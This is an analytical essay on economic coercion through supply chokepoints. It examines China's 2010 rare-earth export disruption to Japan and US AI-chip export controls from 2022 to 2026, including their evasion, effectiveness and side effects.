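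The hardest part of producing rare earths is separating them after mining. The elements behave so alike that a refinery has to do this a little at a time. It dissolves the ore in acid and mixes the solution with a solvent that takes up one element slightly more readily than its neighbour. Suppose each round doubles the ratio of the wanted element to the unwanted one. An even mixture becomes 2 to 1 after one round, 4 to 1 after two, and about 1,000 to 1 after ten, or 99.9 per cent purity. Real plants need many more rounds, because neighbouring elements are often harder to separate and some of the wanted metal stays behind each time. A refinery may have hundreds of tanks in a row, which its engineers have to adjust for each ore.

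China accounts for about 61 per cent of rare-earth mining but 92 per cent of processing, according to more recent IEA figures cited by HumanProgress. A country can therefore open a mine and still depend on China to process the ore.

China's hold on the heavy rare earths also has a geological cause. In the warm, wet south of the country, rain has washed the metals out of the bedrock and concentrated them in shallow clay. Small operators can leach them on site with ammonium sulphate, which is cheap but causes a lot of pollution. Myanmar has similar deposits but sends all its output to China, according to *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions* by Wang, Cook and Teixeira.

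### From the quota cut to the last delayed shipments

Ifri's *Spat in the East China Sea Offers Lesson on Raw Material Dependence* (2010) quotes Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful politician, as saying in 1992 that "there is oil in the Middle East; there are rare earths in China". China kept encouraging rare-earth exports for years afterwards. Its policy changed as Chinese factories needed more of the metals and officials wanted more of the profitable manufacturing, such as magnet-making, done in China. The government abolished a tax refund for exporters in 2005, introduced export duties in 2007 and lowered the export quota each year.

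In July 2010 China cut its rare-earth export quota for the second half of the year by 72 per cent from the same period of 2009. The full-year quota fell from 50,145 tons in 2009 to 30,258 in 2010, according to *Case study Rare earth elements*. Japan bought about half of China's rare-earth exports and was already asking China to relax the quota when the dispute over the fishing boat began.

On 7 September a Chinese trawler rammed two Japanese coast guard ships near the Senkaku Islands. Japan administers these uninhabited islands, and China claims them as the Diaoyu Islands. Japan sent the crew home but held the captain, Zhan Qixiong, and on 19 September it extended his detention.

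Officials at two Japanese trading companies said China had halted their shipments on Tuesday 21 September (Yuasa 2010, *Traders*). That Friday, Japanese prosecutors announced they would free the captain, and he left Japan the next day. Chinese customs offices began clearing some shipments a few days later.

The disruption continued long after the captain's release. On 24 October, Japan's trade minister, Akihiro Ohata, was still urging China to resume exports, according to domain-b's *China-Japan territorial stand off hits rare earths imports into Japan* (2010). Chinese customs officials also held up shipments to the United States and Europe for about ten days that month. Trade resumed in early November, according to the Carnegie Council's *Rare Earths Diplomacy* (2010), while NATO StratCom COE's *The 2010 Senkaku crisis* dates the full return of shipments to Japan to 29 November.

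### The dispute over whether there was an embargo

China never announced an embargo, and Premier Wen Jiabao denied in October that there was one. Sceptics think the July quota cut may explain the shortage. Exporters were quickly using up the year's allowance, and one of the Japanese traders in Yuasa's report expected it to run out at the end of September anyway. The commerce ministry later said that China had exported 32,200 tons in the first nine months of the year, 16,000 of them to Japan, according to *half of rare earth exports went to japan* (2010). The total is more than the quota for the whole year, although the two figures may not count the same products.

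Johnston's *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013) provides the most detailed evidence for doubting that China imposed an embargo. Johnston examined Japanese customs records for six categories of rare earths at the four ports that handle most of Japan's rare-earth imports, which gives 24 figures a month. If Beijing had ordered a complete stop, imports should have fallen in every category at every port. Instead, 46 per cent of the figures rose from August to September, and 17 per cent from September to October. Johnston concludes that if there was an embargo, it was "a very ragged one". Amy King and Shiro Armstrong's *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* (East Asia Forum, 2013) raises similar doubts, citing the trade data and the timing of the quota cut, which came before the collision.

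The September figures are very weak evidence of whether exports stopped. If they stopped on 21 September and ships took three to five days to reach Japan, the last cargoes would have arrived between the 23rd and the 25th. Japan would have lost at most about a week of arrivals, or less than a quarter of the month's imports, and high imports in the first three weeks could easily have offset that loss. October is a better test, and five-sixths of Johnston's figures for that month did not rise. This is consistent with a broad reduction or with exporters running out of quota, but not with a complete stop.

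Monthly figures have other weaknesses. A customs category can combine a cheap metal with a scarce one, so a buyer might lose its dysprosium supply while total tonnage barely changed. Figures for the value of trade are worse, because a rise in price can offset a fall in quantity. Smugglers may also have kept some of the totals up. The data can therefore rule out a complete and lasting stop, but not a selective one that lasted a week or two.

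Wang and colleagues rely on what people in the trade reported at the time. Japan's trade ministry surveyed 152 firms that autumn and received 66 replies. Of those firms, 31 traded in rare earths, and all 31 had met obstacles. According to Vekasi, 45 per cent of the 31 reported that goods were stuck in the customs area, 35 per cent that customs had refused their export licences, and 25 per cent that officials had demanded new paperwork they could not supply. A rare-earth executive in China told the Japanese newspaper *Asahi* that customs officials had instructed his company to "stop exports until the 29th". Traders also reported that officials were discouraging exports by producers with plenty of quota left, which the quota cut does not explain.

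Chinese statements partly support this side. On 26 September the commerce minister, Chen Deming, suggested on television that businesses might be holding back shipments out of patriotism. In late 2012 an article in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, stated that China had in fact halted exports, without admitting to sanctions.

The survey is good evidence that something changed at Chinese ports after 21 September, but weaker evidence that Beijing ordered it, because the firms met different obstacles and could not know who was behind them. Japanese firms and officials also had a reason to exaggerate, as Vekasi points out. Most plausibly, Chinese officials deliberately held up many shipments to Japan for a week or more, unevenly and without a public order, while the smaller quota kept supplies tight for the rest of the year. We still don't know what level of government made the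 decision.

China announced no ban, which helped it because a government can hardly challenge an undeclared ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), as Physics Today's *Trade officials consider how to react to China’s rare-earth policy* (2010) noted. But without announcing a ban, China could not openly promise to restore supplies in return for a concession.

### Whether the cut-off freed the captain

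China demanded the captain's release and got it three days after the shipments stopped. The Washington think tank CNAS (2010) thought the rare-earth restrictions were part of the reason. If so, they worked much faster than the restrictions in any of the oil cases.

However, the stoppage had barely begun to do damage. Manufacturers often kept enough rare earths for three to five months, and one trading company expected little effect on its business. If the stoppage influenced Japan's decision, it was because Japan feared what might follow.

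China was also pressuring Japan in many other ways. It summoned the Japanese ambassador six times in a week, sometimes late at night, and suspended talks on gas fields in the East China Sea. It broke off ministerial contacts, discouraged tourism to Japan and excluded Japanese companies from public projects. On 20 September it arrested four Japanese citizens for allegedly photographing military sites. The next day, as the rare-earth shipments stopped, Wen Jiabao publicly threatened further action. Because so much happened within three days, we cannot isolate the effect of stopping the shipments.

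Japan also had its own reasons to release the captain. In 2004 it had quickly released Chinese activists who landed on the islands, and the two governments had reportedly agreed that Japan would deport such people rather than detain them. Johnston reports that Chinese officials expected Japan to do the same in 2010. Releasing one fisherman was therefore a small concession, and close to what Japan had done before.

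China won no concession beyond the captain's release. On 25 September it asked for an apology and compensation, which the Japanese prime minister, Naoto Kan, called "unthinkable". Japan kept its claim to the islands, and in 2012 it bought three of them from their private owner, which started a more serious crisis. Rare-earth shipments were still disrupted after Japan had met China's demand to free the captain, which also fits poorly with coercion.

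China did not cut off Japan's rare earths in 2012, although the Chinese press discussed doing so. Seaman (2012), in *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*, gives two likely reasons. Factories in China had complained in 2010 that they could not get Japanese parts made with rare earths, so the restriction had hurt Chinese workers as well. Japan had also become much less dependent on China since then.

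### Prices, smuggling and lower demand

Rare-earth prices rose most after the Chinese fishing captain had returned home. Quotas and panic buying pushed the price of cerium from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to a peak of $150.55 in the summer of 2011, about 36 times as much. Several factors then brought it down to about $5 by 2014.

Some Chinese exporters evaded the quotas because the metals cost far less inside China than outside, so smuggling them out was very profitable. According to Vekasi, industry experts estimated that illegal mines had supplied almost half of China's exports even before 2010. Chinese authorities seized 769 tons of smuggled rare-earth products in 2011. In *Rare earths and China's self-correcting folly*, Beattie (2015) finds it ironic that Chinese firms got round their own government's quotas with the tricks they had learned for evading foreign trade barriers.

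Buyers also found they could manage with less. In October 2010 the Japanese government offered about 42 billion yen (roughly $500 million) in subsidies to reduce dependence on China. Of the 160 projects that qualified, 65 were for using less of the rare earths or replacing them, 62 were for recycling, and only 7 were for finding other suppliers. Magnet makers learned to meet up to 30 per cent of their needs from their own factory waste, and some glassmakers replaced cerium with zirconium in their polishing powders.

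Japan imported 28,500 tons of rare earths in 2010 but only 6,100 tons in the first half of 2012. A weak economy and the earthquake of March 2011 accounted for much of this fall, so new technology can't explain all of it. The American Geosciences Institute reports a US Defense Department finding that world demand for rare earths also fell, by 11.8 per cent between 2010 and 2013, while supply grew.

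In March 2012 the United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the WTO about China's export quotas and duties. China argued that it was conserving resources and protecting the environment. A WTO panel found that the quotas served China's industrial policy, and in 2014 the WTO rejected China's defence. China abolished the quotas at the start of 2015, but by then they mattered much less. In January 2013 China's rare-earth exports were 38 per cent lower than a year earlier because of weak foreign demand, according to *China's rare earths exports sluggish from low demand*. Beattie credits the market at least as much as the trade rules for China's defeat.

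### Lynas and Molycorp

High prices in 2011 encouraged investors to pay for new mines and refineries, which then had to sell their output at the low prices that followed. The American company Molycorp borrowed heavily to reopen the Mountain Pass mine and build a new refinery there. It filed for bankruptcy in June 2015 with about $1.7 billion of debt. New owners later restarted the mine, but for several years they sent its output to China for refining.

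Lynas, an Australian company, had the same problem and survived. It owned a rich deposit at Mount Weld in Western Australia and was building a refinery in Malaysia. In 2011 Japan's state resources agency, JOGMEC, and the trading house Sojitz agreed to provide $250 million. In return Lynas would send Japan about 8,500 tons of rare earths a year for ten years. The refinery started up around the end of 2012, after prices had fallen a long way. Its Japanese lenders repeatedly gave it more time to repay and charged it less interest. Quartz's *Japan’s rare earths strategy has lessons for US, Europe* describes this as a rescue from collapse.

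A commercial lender would have had little reason to be so patient. The Japanese government was willing to support an unprofitable supplier as a kind of insurance, because it wanted a source outside China. The United States let Molycorp, its only large producer, fail.

### Market forces or government action

The political scientist Eugene Gholz argued in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014) that market responses undermined China's restriction. China's power faded within a few years, although it had seemed to have every advantage, including a near-monopoly, customers with few substitutes, and a government willing to restrict exports. Exporters smuggled the metals out or turned them into simple alloys that the quota did not cover. Users redesigned their products. Molycorp and Lynas had begun to plan new production before the crisis, because investors had seen China's quotas shrinking.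 Gholz advised governments not to overreact to such scares.

He was right about prices and about how quickly buyers adapted. But a year after he wrote, Molycorp, one of his two main examples of new supply, went bankrupt. The other, Lynas, survived with help from a government. Markets ended the shortage, but they did not keep a second source of supply open after prices fell.

Vekasi's study tests whether Japan looked for other suppliers because of the alleged embargo or because of higher prices and smaller quotas. She measures diversification with an inverted version of Hirschman's index, in which 0 means a single supplier and numbers near 1 mean many. With ten possible suppliers, a country that buys 90 per cent from one and 10 per cent from another scores 0.2, and a country that splits its purchases 60, 30 and 10 per cent among three suppliers scores 0.6. Japan and the United States both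 scored around 0.2 from 2005 to 2009. Japan later reached about 0.6, while the United States fell back to about 0.4 in 2013 and 2014.

Vekasi used monthly data from 2005 to 2014 to estimate how much diversification increased after September 2010, controlling for prices and quotas. For Japan the estimated effect was 0.144, more than four times its margin of statistical error. For the United States it was 0.013, too small to distinguish from zero. Both countries faced the same quotas and world prices, but only Japan was the apparent target of a political cut-off. Vekasi concludes that the threat itself made Japan diversify, and that China undermined its own position by using it.

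Vekasi's comparison with the United States is persuasive, but her main test only separates the months before the embargo from those after it. Anything else that changed in Japan but not in the United States after September 2010, such as the 2011 earthquake, could also affect the result. She therefore ran a second test that replaced the date with the number of Google searches for rare earths, and again found an effect for Japan and none for the United States. The findings don't depend on whether Beijing ordered an embargo, since Japanese companies would have acted on their belief that it had.

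China also learned from 2010. Yang, a political scientist in Taiwan, finds that Beijing worked to counter Japan's efforts to diversify its supply and tightened state control of the industry. It merged mines into a few state-owned groups, which made it harder for smugglers and independent exporters to evade a future restriction.

### Japan's dependence a decade later

China supplied about 90 per cent of Japan's rare earths before the crisis, or 82 per cent counting only direct imports in 2010. The direct share fell to 49 per cent in the first half of 2012, but this overstates the change because Japanese traders had begun to route Chinese material through other countries to make shipments harder to stop. Vietnam supplied nearly 13 per cent of Japan's imports and Laos almost 2 per cent, although Laos had no working rare-earth mine and Vietnam was not yet producing much. If all the material from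 Vietnam and Laos came from China, China's real share was about 64 per cent.

A decade after the crisis, China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports was 58 per cent. The Japanese government wanted it below 50 per cent by 2025, but in 2024 it was still about 60 per cent.

Even so, the decline from 90 to 58 per cent greatly reduced China's leverage from light rare earths. In the price formula of Clayton and colleagues, with an elasticity of 2, withholding 90 per cent of a buyer's imports raises the price index of those imports tenfold, while withholding 58 per cent raises it by a factor of 2.4.

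Vekasi acknowledges that the total obscures the heavy rare earths, because Japanese customs data do not list dysprosium or terbium separately. Japan relied on China for nearly all of its supply of both metals in 2010 and still did in 2024. Lynas's ore contains a little of each, but the company did not separate dysprosium commercially until 2025. Some Japanese firms reduced their need for these metals, and in 2016 Honda and Daido Steel announced a magnet for hybrid-car motors that contained no heavy rare earths. Most makers of heat-resistant magnets still needed them in January 2026, when China banned exports to Japan of goods with possible military uses, as Marine Link's *Japan imports rare earths from China fell 5.7% year-on-year in January* (2026) reported.

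## Export controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The United States has openly restricted AI chips through export controls, which are legal rules that ban certain goods, software or services from leaving a country or require a licence to export them. Chinese officials, by contrast, held up rare earth shipments to Japan in 2010 without any public order. The United States issued its first broad chip rules in October 2022 and has changed them every year since. The original purpose was denial, as with uranium in the 1940s, and the US government named no concession that would have let China buy the best chips again. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

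### How companies make an AI chip

Nvidia, an American company, supplies about 86 per cent of AI chips but has no factory to make them. Its engineers design the circuits with specialised software and send the design to TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the circuits onto silicon discs, called wafers, with machines that project the pattern in light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines. TSMC then packages the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that keep the processor supplied with data.

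Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compiled the shares in the table.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | 86% |
| Design software | Three firms | 74% |
| Most advanced processors | Factories in Taiwan | 92% |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | 90% |
| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 100% |
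| Other chipmaking equipment | Five firms | 70% |
| Silicon wafers | Five firms | 90% |

Akimitsu takes the figure for Taiwan's factories from research published in 2021. TSMC has since opened a plant in Arizona, so the share may be lower now. In high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the largest firm has 57 per cent of the market, and Akimitsu's concentration index implies that the other two have 21 or 22 per cent each. The largest firm and one of the others are South Korean, so South Korea makes almost four-fifths of the HBM. Japanese companies are important suppliers of wafers, chemicals and chipmaking equipment.

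Many of these inputs make up only a small part of a chip's cost, so Akimitsu concludes that their price hardly matters and that the danger at such chokepoints is losing access to them.

### Washington's dependence on its partners

The United States controls much of the AI chip supply chain only through foreign companies and governments. Its main legal tool is the foreign direct product rule, which requires an American licence for certain goods made abroad with American technology. TSMC uses American equipment and design software, so Washington claims authority over chips that never enter the United States. The United States also depends on TSMC, because Nvidia would have almost nothing to sell if TSMC stopped work.

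The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping any EUV machine to China, and in 2023 Japan and the Netherlands added controls on other chipmaking equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) attributes this cooperation to shared worry about Chinese capabilities and to the partners' alliances with the United States. But the allies' rules are narrower than the American ones. *Balancing the Ledger*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that they apply only within each country's own territory, so companies can keep trading with China through foreign subsidiaries. The European Commission would like the power to control chip exports itself, but all 27 member states would have to agree.

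During the Cold War, two companies were enough to breach the export controls of such a coalition. The United States and its allies ran a joint committee, CoCom, to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke CoCom's rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machines. Soviet submarines then got quieter propellers, which made them harder for NATO to track.

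### The rules of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule covered advanced chips, the equipment for making them, particular buyers and uses, and work by Americans for Chinese chipmakers. According to the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls*, Chinese semiconductor output in the first two months of 2023 was 17 per cent lower than a year earlier. That figure includes ordinary chips, which the rule did not cover, and chip sales were falling worldwide at the time, so the controls probably explain only part of the drop.

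The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, required a licence for chips that both scored at least 4,800 for processing power and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips. The score was a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, as it performed 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992, and exchanged exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

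Nvidia then made a version for China, the A800, which had the same processing power but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second. It modified its newer H100 in the same way to make the H800. BIS later judged that these chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to a CSIS report reposted by The Republic of Agora (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models (*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026). R1 attracted wide attention in January 2025 because it came close to the best American models at a much lower cost.

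In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange test, so companies could no longer avoid the controls by slowing a chip's connections. It also began to count processing power per square millimetre, to stop companies from dividing one powerful chip into several small ones. The new rules covered more kinds of chipmaking equipment and required licences to export it to 21 more countries under American arms embargoes, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. BIS also required licences to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips stayed outside China.

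Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to comply with the export limits. Its total processing performance was about 2,400, against about 15,800 for the H100, but it had fast memory, which made it useful for inference (running a trained model for users). *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) predicted that each new limit would likewise lead to more use of chips just below it. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, also needed for its own products.

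### The worldwide rule of January 2025

By the end of Biden's term, officials worried about chips reaching China through other countries. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers with different access. Buyers that accepted American safety and security conditions could have received large clusters, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The rule therefore combined denying chips to China with bargaining over how other buyers used theirs.

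Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after complaints from industry and partner governments, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains.

After the Diffusion Rule was withdrawn, exporters could argue that the licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad had gone too, because BIS had moved it into the part of the regulations that the rule created. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the requirement had applied all along. The guidance did not make data centres stop using chips they might have received without a licence, according to Hogan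 Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*.

### From denial to sales, 2025 and early 2026

The Trump administration blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied the president. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television that the United States wanted to sell China enough for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes how this plan went badly, as Chinese officials told developers not to buy the H20 and, a few weeks later, the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

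Lutnick had openly described making the trade more attractive, which is one of the ways to build leverage that follow from Hirschman's theory. China responded by banning the foreign product, as governments do in the simple model of Clayton and colleagues. It could do this because it had another supplier, Huawei, though an inferior one.

From 15 January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began reviewing each application, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The H200 has between six and seven times the H20's processing score. Exporters had to certify that American customers had enough supply, have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and check who would use them, including remote users. The White House also wanted a 25 per cent surcharge, so raising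 revenue had become one of the aims. *The Economics of Compute Export Controls* quotes the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, as calling the policy "strategically incoherent and unenforceable".

It is hard to find coercion by Washington in these decisions. Some of Trump's critics assumed that the H20 decision was a concession ahead of trade talks in which China could use rare earths as leverage. If so, Washington was giving up a restriction to obtain rare earths, and China was applying the pressure. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* reported that Beijing had still not approved imports of the H200.

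### The rule of November 2026 on renting chips abroad

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and use it over the internet. The data centre's owner did not have to be Chinese.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security tried to restrict remote access to advanced chips with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. A data centre that already serves such customers has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

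The threshold is a total processing score of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. For comparison, the largest American training clusters of 2025 had about 100,000 chips. Morrison Foerster explains that sites sharing work over a network count as one, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites.

BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt if the exporters report their shipments. The rule formally ends the Diffusion Rule and tightens checks on factories that make chips for foreign designers. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights had found a processor made by TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip.

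The new rule's purpose towards China is again denial, and the government says in the text that it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models. The government also uses the rule to coerce countries that tolerate evasion. It threatens them with import restrictions and tighter chip controls, which they can avoid by policing their own data centres.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Stan's *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), had never seen this before. The same export laws can cover more than chips. In June 2026 the government used them to restrict foreign access to two of Anthropic's AI models, as *Sovereign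 by necessity?* (2026) describes.

Congress may add to these controls. On 3 December 2026 lawmakers were considering stricter chip controls as part of the annual defence bill and wanted Trump's approval first, according to the Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*. The House of Representatives had already passed a bill on remote access by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

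### How many chips China has

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. The American chips were also better on average, so the gap in compute was larger than three to one.

The Chinese total consisted of 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million Huawei chips. Nvidia's weakened chips, most of them sold legally, made up almost three-fifths of it, so in these figures the largest gap in the controls was the legal limit that allowed those sales. The projection left out smuggled chips and assumed that H20 deliveries would go roughly as planned, which the bans on both sides then made less likely.

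The CSIS figure for Huawei's output covers both 2024 and 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because American officials have a reason to make the controls look effective and Huawei has reasons to hide its capacity.

Huawei's main difficulty is manufacturing. Its Chinese supplier, SMIC, has no EUV machines. In 2022 SMIC surprised experts by using older equipment to make chips of the "7-nanometre" generation, which TSMC had reached in 2018. It used a method called multi-patterning, in which a machine that can't print very fine lines in one exposure prints some of them, shifts slightly and prints the rest in between. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, so the factory makes fewer good chips per day and each costs more.

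FDD, a Washington think tank that favours strict controls, argued in 2025 that Chinese companies as a result need more chips, more electricity and larger buildings to do the same work. The research group Epoch AI supports this in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026). It estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips use more power for the same work.

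Comparing two sites can mislead, since China might spread its chips over more places, but the comparison is still relevant to training the largest models, which is easiest when many chips sit close together. CSIS argued in 2025 that China could win without having as many chips as the United States if it gathered enough for one leading laboratory. It thought China could already match clusters of 100,000 chips, but would struggle if a single model needed millions by 2030.

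Huawei's chips are now good enough for at least one major developer to run models on. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling a substantial part of the live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Running a model is easier than training one, because a company can divide users' requests among many separate machines, while chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. But using Huawei's chips to run models frees Nvidia chips for training.

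### Smuggling, rented chips and copied answers

Phenomenal World put the Chinese black market in restricted chips at $1 billion. A US House committee concluded that DeepSeek had obtained restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. A headline shown with The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* connects a former Megaspeed executive to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China, though some of those sales may have been legal.

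If a chip and its share of a server cost $30,000, $1 billion buys about 33,000 chips and $7 billion about 230,000. The larger number is 5 per cent of the CSIS total for China. But smugglers have little reason to smuggle weak chips, and by processing score, 230,000 H100s equal about 1.5 million H20s, which would be a large addition to China's compute.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has few ways to detect violations of its controls on AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, observes that export controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and whether it has moved to a third country, but provide no technical means of doing either.

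Nobody has published a good total for the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and CSIS left them out of its count, but they appear to be important. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses foreign data centres entirely. The claim seems credible because a Chinese company gains little from admitting that it depends on American chips, although companies often exaggerate the harm from rules they want relaxed.

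Chinese developers can also benefit from American compute without using the chips. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The new model gains some of the strong model's abilities at a fraction of the original cost. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as the Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reported.

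Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) quotes an American official who says that Washington considers distillation the main reason China is catching up. Two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls do little to preserve the American lead while American companies sell access to their models.

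### Whether the controls slowed China or helped its chip industry

Chinese AI development has continued. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 of them by Chinese organisations and 68 by American ones. In July 2026, Chinese models that anyone can download accounted for about 66 per cent of use on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models. However, the number of models does not measure their quality, and OpenRouter's customers may care more about price than most AI users do. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones.

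Critics argue that the controls gave Huawei a protected market. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) predicts that a cut-off would lead China to develop its own chips more effectively. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* calls Huawei the main beneficiary, because Chinese customers who once preferred American chips now design their products around Huawei's chips.

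Supporters of the controls reply that China had decided on self-sufficiency long before they were imposed. FDD notes that China announced ambitious targets for making its own chips in 2015, and that the chip controls only began to take shape after 2019. Perry World House adds that the Chinese government knows the United States could restrict chips at any time, so it will keep subsidising Chinese chipmakers even while China can buy from Nvidia.

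The two sides are partly measuring different things, China's compute and the strength of its chip industry. Without controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought millions of Nvidia's best chips and far fewer of Huawei's, leaving China with more compute and a weaker chip industry. The controls could therefore have both slowed Chinese AI and strengthened Huawei. When Huawei put an advanced Chinese-made chip in a phone in 2023, Beijing presented it as proof of success, while Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, said it showed the controls were working because the chip was years behind. CEPA's *US China Tech Controls Face Problematic Diagnosis* sets out both readings.

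The most careful evidence that controls encourage innovation comes from a 2007 American rule restricting exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials removed 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only those removed from the draft, before and after 2007.

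The firms that lost access raised their research spending by 49 per cent and their patent applications by 41 per cent relative to the other firms. Their Chinese suppliers' patent applications in the restricted technologies more than quadrupled. But the firms' imports of the restricted goods from all countries fell by 55 per cent, so other foreign sellers did not make up for the lost American supplies.

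Officials spared some products partly because China could buy them elsewhere. Firms that import such products may behave differently even without controls, which weakens the comparison. Patents also don't show that a firm can make something as good as the product it lost. A company can file many patents without being able to build an EUV machine, which depends on hundreds of specialised suppliers. The study makes it likely that the chip controls increased Chinese research, but it doesn't show how soon this will produce competitive chips.

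*The Chip War with China Is Failing*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that by 2024 China made only 13.6 per cent of its own chipmaking equipment, against a target of about 50 per cent for 2025. The article is critical of the controls but accepts that they delayed China's access to the most advanced manufacturing by several years.

Federal Reserve researchers cited by Lawfare found that chip controls reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion. Lost sales could eventually weaken the companies' research too, although *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation.

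### When strict controls backfire

A very strict export control can do more than a mild one to create a competitor. Suppose a Chinese company must spend $10 billion to develop a good AI chip and earns $5,000 on each one it sells. It must sell 2 million to break even. If Chinese buyers can get a slightly weakened Nvidia chip, they may buy only 500,000 of the new ones, so the company doesn't develop the chip. If the US government bans every Nvidia chip, they may buy 3 million, and the company makes a profit of $5 billion.

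Park (2021), in *A Model of the Chip War*, formally models how firms respond when a government uses a chokepoint to hold back another country's industry. In the model, the restriction makes room for less productive firms that could not have competed before. Unless almost all existing firms and almost all newcomers cooperate with the sanction, it fails in the long run and the sanctioning country's own firms lose business to foreign ones.

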